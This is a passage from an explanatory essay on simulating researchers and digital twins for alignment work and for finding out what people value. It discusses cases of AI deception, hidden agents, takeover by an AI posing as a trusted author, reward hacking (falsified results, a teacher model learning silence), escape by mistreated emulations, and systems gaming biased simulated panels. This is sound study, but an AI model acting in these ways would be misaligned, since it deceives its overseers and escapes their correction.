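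Further training can also change the character gradually. One commenter on the persona selection model quotes *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a company trains an honest assistant and then trains it heavily on long tasks. The assistant slowly stops applying its standard of honesty to convenient turns of phrase, and it starts to gather information and resources for their own sake instead of to help users. The scenario is fictional, but a simulated Lincoln trained to win contracts would be under the same pressure. Marks and colleagues have the intuitive impression that their theory predicted behaviour no worse in 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they expect that much more training could produce aims that don't belong to any persona.

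An honest character doesn't guarantee an honest system. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know and Alice never gets the question. The user still gets a false impression of what the system knows, and using more honest characters wouldn't change that.

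## Using simulated researchers to solve alignment

A company that can simulate its best negotiator could also simulate an AI safety researcher. *Project "MIRI as a Service"* proposes simulating researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Ideally, they would agree to upload their minds, and thousands of copies running much faster than people might solve alignment within years or even months. Until that is possible, the proposal suggests fine-tuning the best available language model on everything a researcher has written, and repeating this whenever a better model comes out. People could ask the fine-tuned model how to get around a set of security measures, or how their own simple solution to alignment might go terribly wrong.

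John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls simulating researchers the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". But he expects it to work only if people are already fairly close to solving alignment, even assuming that training produces a genuine imitator with no hidden aims. He thinks the arguments for it are good. Simulated researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have, and might do better because they can run faster than real time. Imitating people is also a simple training goal, and a good imitation is about as well aligned as the person.

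### Asking for an essay from 2050

In the ideal version, simulated researchers live and work in a stable environment for a long time, but people usually have in mind a language model that predicts what researchers will write. Wentworth's example is prompting a model for one of his own posts from 2050.

Asking a model for a "johnswentworth" post from 2050 is useful only if the model can go well beyond existing writing. But a model that forecasts well enough may also predict that an AI will take over the world before 2050. The most likely author of the post would then be an AI posing as johnswentworth, and it would presumably write whatever helped bring about its takeover. The model has to forecast well enough to be useful but not well enough to predict a takeover, and nobody knows whether the gap between those two levels of ability is large. Asking for a post from next year would be safer,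 but the post would contain fewer new ideas.

Researchers in a simulated environment don't have this problem, because no AI takes over in their world. A developer might hope to get the same result with a prompt that describes a world without dangerous AI. However, a prompt only gives the model evidence about which world a text comes from. If $w$ stands for a possible world, the model's prediction is

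$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{text} \mid w, \text{prompt})$$

A dangerous AI in 2050 might also write that nobody had built a dangerous AI, so the prompt doesn't rule out worlds that contain one. A counterfactual would replace the model's distribution over worlds, $P(w \mid \text{prompt})$, with one that excludes those worlds, however much probability the model assigns them. Developers would have to alter the model's internals to do that. Wentworth mentions early work of this kind but doubts that it could handle anything as complicated as a world where researchers solve alignment in peace.

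### Five bits or twenty

Wentworth measures how much help people need in bits of optimisation. If the chance of success on the current course is $p$, the number of bits is

$$b = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

Each bit doubles the chance, so raising a chance of 1 in 32 to certainty takes $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits, and raising a chance of one in a million to certainty takes about 20. Five bits would raise a chance of one in a million only to about 1 in 31,000.

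Wentworth claims that imitation can supply only a limited number of bits. Suppose developers manage to restrict a model to worlds in which AI doesn't take over. If the model had assigned those worlds a probability of one in a million, most of them may be worlds where a nuclear war or an asteroid ended AI research and destroyed nearly everything else. Hardly any would contain researchers doing their work, so the developers would have to specify the world they want in much more detail.

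One commenter replied that an unlikely world needn't be a strange one. If rain and sunshine are equally likely each day, any particular sequence of weather over 20 days has a chance of about one in a million, or 20 bits, yet a model can easily simulate it. Developers could therefore specify a series of ordinary facts that make dangerous AI less likely. For example, rain in certain districts might keep some voters at home and so elect politicians who regulate AI strictly. The commenter acknowledged that the model might infer from such a suspicious pattern that an AI was controlling the weather. Still, the example shows that the number of bits doesn't measure danger by itself, since scientific progress may be hard to explain without a powerful AI even when it is no less likely than a harmless sequence of weather.

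Another commenter proposed simulating the same day of a researcher's work repeatedly, to avoid predicting the distant future. Each time the day restarts, the researcher has no memory of the earlier runs, but he has a written record of all the work he did in them. After thousands of restarts he could have done decades of research, while hardly any time has passed in the outside world. If the chance of an AI takeover were 2% a year, a forecast 24 years ahead would have a 38% chance of including one, compared with about 1 in 18,000 for a single day. The real researcher could also check the model's predictions from time to time.

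This seems to be the best of the replies, but the written record creates new problems. The researcher keeps only what he wrote down, and eventually reading his notes would take all day. The notes are also evidence about the world, and since no real person has ever woken up to find ten years of his own work dated that morning, the model would again be predicting something very unusual.

A commenter also pointed out that the model's output changes the future it is predicting, and argued that if the output doubles the chance of success, the only consistent forecast is success. But a zero chance of success stays zero when doubled, so a forecast of certain failure would be just as consistent.

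If a model with human-level general intelligence appeared next month and nobody could delay its release, Wentworth would still ask it for alignment research. He would first ask for research from the near future, and he would read each result before asking for more, in case it contained a warning or a better plan.

### An AI as the likeliest author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) works out a similar plan in more detail. It treats a language model as predicting what a set of "cameras" will show, meaning the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt is evidence that certain text has appeared, and the model infers what kind of world would produce it. The paper proposes choosing prompts that are best explained by people doing good work without AI.

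In a simple test of this approach, GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and wrote that there was no single solution. With "ARC Technical Report" (for the Alignment Research Center) added before the title, it began a report that claimed to present one. The second prompt made such a claim more likely, but it was unclear whether the text was the model's best attempt at a solution.

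A model may also treat a request for future writing as a request for fiction. GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling every training document with its date and web address, so that a prompt can specify a particular site on a future day. Developers could also train the model on documents in chronological order, which gives it practice in predicting later text from earlier text. It might also help to include evidence in the prompt that the page is genuine, such as signed statements from researchers who have checked the solution, or reports that the page wasn't first published on April Fools' Day.

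These remedies are less useful against the paper's main concern, that the model may predict the output of another AI. A date and an address show when and where a text appeared, but not who wrote it. The risk grows with the quality of the work requested. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by people, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a machine. GPT-3.5 ended one essay about the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer".

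Some invented numbers show how this affects a request for alignment research. Suppose people publish a convincing full solution next year in one possible future out of 1,000, while a hidden AI publishes a convincing fake in one out of 100. The chance that a person wrote the solution is then

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

A modest paper that people would publish in half of all futures is 98% likely to be genuine, if the chance of a fake is unchanged. Naming a trusted researcher as the author doesn't solve the problem of fakes, because an AI trying to manipulate readers would have good reason to use a trusted name.

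This can be dangerous even if the model making the predictions isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human who tries his best to do what a malicious superintelligence would do, and who would be a bad adviser even though he is only human. Like Wentworth, they also recognise a circularity in the plan. Predicting the future is fairly safe if dangerous AI is unlikely anyway, but unsafe if dangerous AI is likely, which is when people most need the predictions.

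Asking about the present has the same problem, because a full solution appearing today would be so surprising that a hidden AI might again be the best explanation. Developers could remove from the training data the information that makes such a solution seem implausible, but this would work only if the model didn't learn to predict their filtering. Hubinger and colleagues still considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models.

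### Whether a good imitation is safe

The dangers described so far come from imitating the wrong author. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a model imitating the right person very probably won't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A model that took control and let everyone die would be easy to tell from a human, so training it to imitate well makes that outcome less likely.

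A commenter on Cohen and Hutter's paper objected that people may have wanted to take control but been unable to. If so, we could learn little from history about what someone would do with such power. Another commenter replied that people lose interest in further wealth, and that few would take large risks to turn $10 million into $10 trillion. The first commenter thought many people would want the $10 trillion, even without other people's consent. This objection matters for simulated researchers because thousands of fast copies would have far more power than the original researcher ever had, and we can't tell from her past behaviour how she would use it.

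Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator might become dangerous on its own. One, from Yudkowsky in 2008, is that some part of the model must choose what to pay attention to in order to predict people well. The goal of this "attention director" is an accurate prediction. Since most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, a clever enough attention director would take over the world and use its computers to improve the prediction.

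Cohen and Hutter reply that the attention director would first have to believe that its choices affect the world. In its experience, its choices have only affected a computation that ends when the prediction comes out. It needs to know a lot about Earth to predict people, but it can know this without connecting its choices to anything on Earth. A theory that includes the connection is more complicated and doesn't explain its past experience any better, so by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, the attention director is unlikely to take that theory seriously.

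They have a different reply to the idea of a hidden agent such as Azazel, who predicts text faithfully until people trust him. They argue that some other part of the network would have to work out what a human would do, and that the agent's only useful job during training would be to approve that part's answers. "A rock could do that," they write, so further training should replace the agent with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

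The reply about the attention director is convincing for a model that only predicts text, but weaker for the leading models of 2026, which developers also train to run programs and carry out tasks. These models' outputs have had effects beyond a single computation, so a theory that connects them to those effects would explain some of the models' experience. Researchers who want to rely on this safety argument would therefore need a model closer to a pure imitator than the assistants companies sell.

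*Alignment as uploading with more steps* supports imitation but doubts that it is safe by default in very large networks. Yudkowsky's comparison of a predictor to an actress suggests that training may produce something smarter than the person, which may not behave like her in new situations. The essay suggests making prediction easier by giving the learner recordings of the person's brain activity. Trainers would then use progressively older recordings, so that the learner can't read off a decision she has already made. The essay also advises against starting from a large language model, so that a failed imitation wouldn't begin much smarter than the person. However, simulating a researcher from her writings depends on having such a model.

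### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A formal guarantee exists for one kind of imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a program that starts with many possible models of a person and gives more weight to those that predict her actions well. Before each step it takes the leading models, and for each action $a$ it uses the lowest probability that any of them gives:

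$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a) = \min_{\pi \in \text{leading models}} \pi(a)$$

If one leading model gives an action a 44% probability and another gives it 11%, the program uses 11%. When the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the program asks the person to choose. As long as the correct model is among the leading models, the program is never more likely to take an action without asking than the real person would be to take it.

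Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client ever quit. Three in eight steps required a recommendation, and the program asked the agent for help with about 487 of these per run, or roughly 4%.

The main theorem concerns bad events. Let $p$ be the probability that an event happens within $t$ steps if the person makes every decision. If the program makes them instead, the probability that the event happens while the correct model stays among the leaders is at most

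$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln x - 3 \ln \ln (1 + x^{1/3})\right)^3}, \qquad x = \frac{t^2 s}{27\,p}, \qquad s = \frac{|A|\,(24/w + 12)}{\alpha^3}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the program's initial weight on the correct model. The designer chooses $\alpha$, and a smaller value lets more models count as leaders. The limit approaches zero as $p$ does, so sufficiently unlikely disasters stay unlikely.

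However, the limit falls extremely slowly as $p$ shrinks. With two actions, 100 steps, $w = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 1/100$, it stays above 1 until $p$ is below about $10^{-4600}$, and a limit above 1 guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that safe imitation is possible in principle than for setting safety margins. The guarantee is much stronger for things the person would never do. If her probability of doing something is exactly zero, the program's is also zero as long as the correct model is among the leaders. In this example, there is at least a 98% probability that the correct model is always among them.

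Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses. The program's initial set of models must include a correct one of the person, which is often unrealistic, and the designer must estimate $w$ to choose $\alpha$ well. The theorem also assumes that the world responds the same way whether the person or the program acts. This assumption would probably fail for a simulated researcher, because colleagues who knew about the simulation would treat it differently from the real researcher.

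She would also have to be available to answer questions. Suppose 100 copies run at 100 times human speed, each makes one decision per minute of its own time, and each asks her about one in 1,000. The real researcher would get 600 questions an hour.

### Rewarding the copy for good results

Even a perfect copy is only as good at research as the original, so developers would be tempted to improve it by rewarding good results. To keep it from changing too much, they can limit how far the improved system $\pi$ departs from the imitator $\beta$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

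$$D(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

The divergence is large if the improved system often does things that the imitator would hardly ever do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this limit may fail. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out everything the person would never do, so it gives some of those actions a small probability. Suppose the researcher would never falsify a result, but the imitator gives falsifying a 1% chance. A system that falsifies results 1% of the time then matches the imitator exactly, although its divergence from her is infinite. Training for reward can find such actions and make them more common.

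They tested this with Mixtral, an open language model, playing a teacher. The reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. With a total divergence of 20 allowed per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each silent reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 10, the teacher still moved towards silence, with moderate success.

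A limit of 10 is less strict than it sounds, because starting to stay silent used up most of the allowance and continuing used little more. It sounds strict because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher like this. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it rated the original model's better than those of the model with the limit of 20 in 88.7% of cases.

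The proposed remedy is to measure how far the simulated researcher diverges from a cautious imitator that asks when it is unsure, but nobody knows how to build a practical version of that imitator. Without one, a simulated researcher rewarded for papers that reviewers like may learn to write things the real researcher would never have endorsed. If it does, the argument that the simulation will do no worse than the real researcher no longer applies.

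### A digital Yudkowsky

*Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* asks why nobody is building simulated researchers. Its author would like hundreds of them working in teams. A simulated Yudkowsky could also run millions of clever tests on each new model, and simulated people could help researchers study human values. In the discussion, the author describes using a simulation of himself to criticise ideas, moderate a group chat, prepare data and help design the software that runs it.

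One critic replied that, like models generally, a model trained to speak like someone still invents facts, gets distracted and can't learn from experience. The inability to learn is probably the most serious of these faults for research. A researcher's view of a problem changes when an experiment fails, and what she wrote before the experiment doesn't include the new view. The Kiriluk agent has a memory of past conversations, but its builder still has to correct it every day.

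The critic also objected to the cost. At the time of the discussion, AI Digest's shared environment ran four agents for two hours a day and cost $3,700 a month. At that rate, 100 agents running day and night would cost about $1.1 million a month. That is about $15 an hour per agent, which would be cheap for good alignment research, so the cost objection depends on the critic's other claim that the models' research was worse than a human's.

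Another participant often asks language models to comment on drafts as Yudkowsky and finds that the comments lack his unique insight. More data, such as a thousand pages of his unedited thoughts, might help, but only Yudkowsky could provide it, and he doesn't seem interested. Turchin's simulation of himself also scored near zero for insight.

A simulated critic needs less insight than a simulated discoverer. If it finds a flaw in a plan, people can check whether the flaw is real, and a false alarm takes up only some of their time. One supporter imagines researchers showing other AI systems to a simulated Yudkowsky and being told "Misaligned!" But a program that gave this answer for every system would need no information about Yudkowsky.

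A reply to *Project "MIRI as a Service"* suggests comparing the simulation's answers with the researcher's own and having him rate the simulation. A good version of this test would use plans he hasn't yet discussed in public, and count how many of his specific objections the simulation and an ordinary assistant each find. If the assistant found just as many, there would be no reason to simulate him. Nobody seems to have run such a test.

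### Assistants that imitate nobody

In 2026, AI systems take part in alignment research as trained assistants that don't imitate anyone, as in the August 2026 work of Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. Assistants also did smaller jobs, such as writing training examples, in some of the experiments described earlier.

An assistant has practical advantages. It doesn't need a large archive of one person's writings or that person's consent, and its developers can train it on any task they can score. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* concedes that pure imitation probably achieves less with the same computing power than the usual method of training a huge model on text and then rewarding it for results. A laboratory that relied only on imitation would risk falling behind its competitors.

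But the main argument for simulated researchers, that they should be about as trustworthy as the people they copy, doesn't apply to an assistant. An assistant's character comes from its training, which may reward results that only look good. This matters more when the work is hard to verify. Others can repeat an experiment, but reviewers of a long argument that some future system will be safe may have to rely partly on the author's judgement and honesty. A faithful simulation of a trusted researcher would be most valuable for such arguments, but its faithfulness would also be hardest to test on them, because reviewers who can't check an argument can't easily tell whether the researcher would have made it.

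For now, it is more realistic to have assistants do the research and to use simulated researchers as extra critics, if they pass a test like the one above. Simulations are best at copying opinions their targets have already expressed, and this arrangement wouldn't require anyone to trust a simulation's conclusions.

### Copies good enough to be wronged

Simulations good enough to replace researchers may also be capable of being harmed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI might create or simulate minds that matter morally and then mistreat or delete them, which he called "mind crime". People could do the same deliberately if they carried out the proposal to run thousands of simulated researchers day and night.

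Simulated researchers may deserve moral concern, because months of original research may require much of what makes a person matter morally. The copy has to care whether a proof works, notice when it is stuck and plan for next week. If it does this through the same mental processes as the researcher, it may also get frustrated and fear being switched off. There would also be many copies. If 1,000 of them worked for the equivalent of ten years each, and there were a 1% chance that they could suffer, the expected amount of experience at stake would be 100 years.

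The counterargument is that copying someone's work doesn't require copying her inner life. Many different processes could produce the same writing, so a model writing "I'm exhausted" in a researcher's style is very weak evidence that anything is exhausted. A future system might likewise do excellent research in her style through processes that have little in common with those in her mind.

But that reply weakens the safety argument. People would trust a simulated researcher with unfamiliar problems because they expect it to reason as the researcher herself would. If it only produces similar text by other means, it may behave very differently on new problems. The more closely its reasoning resembles hers, the more reason there is to trust it and to think it can be wronged. This isn't a strict rule, because nobody knows which features of a mind are necessary for experience, and a copy might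 share her reasoning without having them. Still, developers can't consistently tell the public that a copy is just like her and then deny the resemblance to dismiss its complaints.

A researcher's consent to being copied might solve part of the problem. Cold Takes' *Imagining yourself as a digital person* describes digital people who copy themselves for a single task. The copy then retires to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly to save money. A researcher who would accept that arrangement for herself might reasonably expect her copy to accept it too. But after working alone for a simulated decade, the copy may no longer agree with the researcher who consented. In the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, several people doubted that even their own values would stay the same for that long.

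Mistreatment could also make the copies unsafe. The same essay suggests that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over its original's life. A commenter worried that owners of private servers could do anything to the emulations on them without anyone noticing. The author replied that early emulations could help establish rules against this. They could do so only if someone outside the server gave them rights and enforced those rights.

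Restarting the copy on the same day each time makes the conflict especially clear. It avoids predictions of a dangerous future and gives the copy no time to drift from the original's values. But if the copy can suffer, it could be harmed by always waking to a day's work it doesn't remember agreeing to and never reaching the evening afterward.

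## Using simulated people to find out what people value

Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him write a false sick note, and its developers have never decided what it should do. They could ask the public, but people answer slowly. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed Americans about abortion policy, and participants took a median of 26 minutes to give their views on that one subject. A simulated person can answer questions about any case in seconds, as often as the developers like. It can also talk to a half-trained model that might harm a real user.

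Developers already train and test assistants with simulated users. Researchers have also tried simulated representatives in group decisions, and one proposal would give each person a model that acts for them. In all these uses, errors in the simulation lead to mistakes about what people want.

### Practising on simulated users

A simulated user is a model that writes the human side of a conversation. Most simulated users don't represent a specific person, but they provide the best evidence on what happens when an assistant learns from simulated people.

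In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One simulated user was an ordinary chat model told to play a human, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to OpenAI's models. Two other models scored each conversation, and training reinforced whatever scored well.

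With the role-playing user, training raised the assistant's average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but real people saw no improvement. In the study, 283 participants each worked on a piece of writing with two versions of the assistant side by side. They preferred the version trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The version trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%. The assistants were small and all the tasks involved writing, so these percentages may not carry over to larger models or other kinds of task.

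The role-playing users were probably too orderly. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a travel assistant opens by asking how the user is doing. The human says fine, thanks, while the chat model playing the user says it is good and immediately asks for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across the models tested, these simulated users stated three to seven times as many preferences per message as people did.

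Base models write more like people but sometimes wander off the subject. Kang and colleagues therefore combine the two in a tandem model. The base model proposes several messages $u_1, \ldots, u_N$ for the conversation $c$, and a chat model picks the one it scores highest:

$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{u \in \{u_1, \ldots, u_N\}} s(u, c), \qquad u_i \sim p_{\text{base}}(u \mid c)$$

The chat model isn't allowed to rewrite anything, which keeps its own style out of the text. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 against real users' messages, on a scale where 1 means a program can't tell the two sets of text apart, and the tandem did about as well. The tandem also came closest to matching the order in which people do things like ask, answer and confirm in a conversation. Kang and colleagues measured how realistic the messages were, but not whether practising on them would make an assistant more helpful.

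Simulated users also make assistants look better in tests. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks that normally use a simulated customer. On an index of similarity to these people, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers gave all their details at the start and rarely pushed back when the assistant made a mistake, so the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. Their ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated the assistant's overall performance by 18% of the rating scale.

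Fine-tuning a model on real users does not make it simulate people well in every setting. UserLM-8B, whose method Suh and colleagues followed, scored only 62.0 in the customer tasks. Its small size may explain part of this, but it had also learned from people chatting with an AI rather than from people trying to change a flight. Similarly, digital twins predicted best when the new questions resembled the old ones.

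### Standing in for an absent participant

A simulated representative has to speak for one particular person. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models to write only the criticism, given the question, the opinion the person had written and the draft.

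A representative doesn't have to use its person's exact words. By Jarrett and colleagues' definition it is a good one if the group ends up with an outcome that its members value equally. Let $\pi$ be the behaviour of the real group, $\tilde{\pi}$ the same group with one or more members replaced, and $\tau$ the procedure that turns their words into an outcome $\omega$. The measure is the largest gap in expected value $Q$ over the procedures and values considered:

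$$\max_{\tau,\, Q}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi, \tau)}[Q(\omega)],\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi}, \tau)}[Q(\omega)]\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the outcomes that a group and a procedure produce, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two values. A gap of zero means the replacement made no difference.

Fine-tuned representatives came close to this, losing little or no value even when they replaced the whole group. Models without fine-tuning did significantly worse. But the study used another model to estimate how much each participant would value the result instead of asking them, which Jarrett and colleagues want future work to do.

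The definition also has the awkward consequence that a representative can drop a person's objection and still get a perfect score, if the mediator would have ignored the objection anyway. The mediator tended to disregard criticisms that were far from the rest, so replacing one person at random changed the outcome fairly little, whichever model did the replacing. In one published example, a man accepts a wealth tax but warns that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model's response repeats his warning, while the smaller one's only agrees that the draft captures the nuances. If the mediator ignored the warning, both representatives would lead to the same outcome, though the man probably wouldn't see them as equivalent.

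### Five statements for a hundred people

Fish and colleagues tried to represent dissenters in the result. An ordinary referendum offers fixed options, which may not include a compromise that most voters would have preferred. A language model can write new options and predict who would support them.

In a survey about abortion, 100 Americans answered open questions and rated five sample statements by how well each captured their view. GPT-4o used these responses to predict how each person would rate new statements and to write statements that a whole group might accept. To choose five new statements, the program generated several candidates and kept the one whose 20th-highest predicted rating was highest. It assigned that statement to the 20 people predicted to rate it highest, then repeated the process with the remaining 80 until it had all five.

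Suppose at least 20 people would all rate some possible statement at or above a certain level. If the predictions and statements are perfect, this procedure guarantees that at least one of those people receives a statement that he or she rates at or above that level. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, including those that nobody proposed.

The real predictions were good, but they missed by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two people had rated the same statement differently, the model put them in the right order 83.3% of the time, compared with about 56% for the twins in the 19 survey studies. The comparison is generous because it leaves out ties, but these participants had also just written at length about the subject of the test.

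Fish and colleagues then tested the five statements on a different group of 100 Americans, matching 20 people to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". These ratings from real people are the best result so far for simulated preferences in a collective decision. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), applies the approach to unstructured text, such as suggestions for improving a city and reviews of drugs.

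### How a panel loses its minority

Suppose 100 people vote on whether assistants should help with false sick notes, and 60 vote yes and 40 vote no. Each person has a simulated twin that copies their vote 70% of the time and otherwise votes yes. All 60 twins of the yes voters vote yes. Of the other 40 twins, 28 vote no and 12 vote yes. The twins' vote is therefore 72 to 28, even though 88% of them match the person they simulate.

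| Real vote (yes–no) | What a twin does when it doesn't copy | Twins' vote | Answers that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | Says yes | 72–28 | 88% |
| 60–40 | Tosses a coin | 57–43 | 85% |
| 40–60 | Says yes | 58–42 | 82% |

The twins that toss a coin match fewer people but give a better estimate of the vote, because their errors partly cancel. In the bottom row, the panel reverses the result. These twins show only 70% of the proposal's opponents as opposed, so the panel shows a majority against it only when more than about 71% of people oppose it.

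The same twins could also undo Fish and colleagues' guarantee. A minority of 25 people is large enough to be protected, but only 17 or 18 of their twins would express their view, fewer than the 20 needed for protection.

Real digital twins do have something like a default answer, and training may be part of the cause. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that much of the reported failure of simulation comes from telling an assistant model to play a person. He had base models write long life stories and then answer surveys as the people in them. The answers matched real distributions of opinion more closely than those from earlier persona methods, including for under-represented groups. Because these people were invented, the result applies to populations, not individuals.

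A more direct remedy is to ask some real people and use their answers to correct the panel. Suppose every adult in a city of a million has a twin like those in the example, and the vote would split 60 to 40. An official asks $n$ adults at random, counts yes as 1 and no as 0, and adds the average difference between people and twins to the panel's result $\bar{t}$:

$$\hat{y} = \bar{t} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - t_i)$$

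Here $h_i$ is a person's answer and $t_i$ is their twin's. The difference averages about −0.12, which corrects the twins' estimate from 0.72 to 0.60. With 100 people, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary poll of 100. The twins therefore reduce the number of real people needed by more than half, even though their own estimate is wrong. Adding more twins without asking any real people would not remove that error.

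This correction works for the total but can still miss small groups. If 1% of the city has a strong objection for religious reasons, a random sample of 100 has a more than one in three chance of including none of them. The official would have to seek out such groups, which requires knowing that they exist.

### One model for one person

In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the writer Gwern Branwen proposes that each person (the "principal") should have a model trained to share their values and act on them. The model would learn from the principal's emails, chats and other records, and its weights would keep changing as new material came in. It could write, run other AI agents and screen messages for fraud. Gwern has a stake in the idea because he has founded a startup to build such models. In summer 2026 he was still exploring the simplest prototype, starting with about a gigabyte of his own text.

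The model's central feature is that it asks questions. Gwern argues that ordinary records soon stop being informative, because daily life is repetitive and people seldom write about strange cases, and that a few well-chosen questions can reveal more. The model would train several versions of itself, ask the principal when it was uncertain, and learn from the answer so that it wouldn't need to ask again. It would ask often at first, and eventually only a few hard questions a day. If a model could handle 99% of decisions alone, five questions a day would be enough for 500 decisions.

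In politics, a guardian angel could also take part in far more public votes than its principal has time for, consulting her only when it is unsure. Gwern also imagines a single model that simulates every member of the US Congress and could run a debate among hundreds of politicians within minutes.

Asking people directly can correct their twins' errors only if the model can detect when its predictions are uncertain. In the vote on sick notes, 30 twins give a default answer instead of copying their person. If the model flagged those 30 predictions as uncertain, asking the 30 people would restore the result to 60 to 40, but if it treated the default as each person's opinion, nobody would be asked. Comparing several versions of the model helps only if they disagree, and versions built from the same base model could well share the same default.

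Gwern argues that a personal model avoids some of the hardest questions in alignment, such as what is good when everybody disagrees, because its user can say what they want. He doesn't claim this solves alignment in general. The argument is reasonable for one person's essays and email. But in a vote, a million faithful models would reproduce their users' disagreements.

### Opinions people haven't finished forming

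An accurate twin can still be wrong about what someone values. Suppose a woman has said for years that assistants should simply obey their users. Then her father, who is becoming confused, uses one to send his savings to a stranger, and she changes her mind within a day. A perfect twin built the week before would have voted for obedience, even though she already loved her father and disliked fraud. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this gap between what people approve of and what they would want on reflection.

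Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that their representatives carry over people's biases, because the representatives are trained to mimic people rather than to be factual. They present their work as a way to simulate decisions and improve procedures, and don't recommend that representatives replace human accountability.

A developer could have the twin think further by showing it the father's case and asking again. But the woman has never answered the new question, so the developer can't check the twin's answer against hers. If each step of imagined reflection has a 90% chance of going as hers would, the chance that five steps in a row all do is only 59%. Further reflection may also move the twin toward whatever answer the underlying model would rate as reasonable, which would look like wisdom to the model's developers.

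It can also be hard to tell what people value when they don't do what they intend. Kang and colleagues recommend asking a simulated person what they have just done rather than what they plan to do, because people often don't carry out their plans. That is good advice for predicting behaviour, but when a man always means to visit his brother and never goes, it is less clear which answer shows his values.

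*Guardian Angels* treats values as unfinished. One of its principles is that the model should help its principal develop ideals and a personality, instead of settling for the ones she has now. Another forbids guiding her in any way that doesn't derive from her. The two are hard to combine, since even choosing which question to ask directs her attention. But if the model asks her about a confused old man and she answers for herself, she can at least notice the question and dispute it, which she can't do if her simulated twin does the reflecting overnight.

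Letting people revise their twins therefore corrects mistakes and also gives them an occasion to think. But many won't bother. If half of the 12 misrepresented people in the sick-note vote checked and fixed their twins, the panel's result would still be 66 to 34, and the people who never checked might be those with the least time.

### Learning to please the panel

A fixed panel gives a biased answer, and a system that trains against the panel can learn to exploit this bias, which is another case of Goodhart's law. Suppose the system can propose one of two rules, and that twins say yes whenever they don't copy their person's view. Sixty people in 100 support the first rule, which is familiar. The twins copy their people 70% of the time, so 12 of the 40 opponents' twins also say yes, and the rule gets 72 votes. Only 50 people support the second rule, which concerns something new. The twins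 have less information about this subject and copy their people only 40% of the time, so 30 of the 50 opponents' twins say yes, and the rule gets 80 votes. A system rewarded for the panel's approval will choose the second rule, even though fewer people support it and the twins have less information about it.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns of a similar problem with simulated users that agree with an assistant's mistakes. The assistant can earn approval without doing the task, so the paper proposes also training the simulator to behave more like real users. The risk may be greater when the same model plays the user and grades the assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, assistants rewarded directly by the simulated user satisfied more items on a benchmark's checklists than those with a separate judge, and needed much less computing.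 However, a separate judge might catch the simulator's errors.

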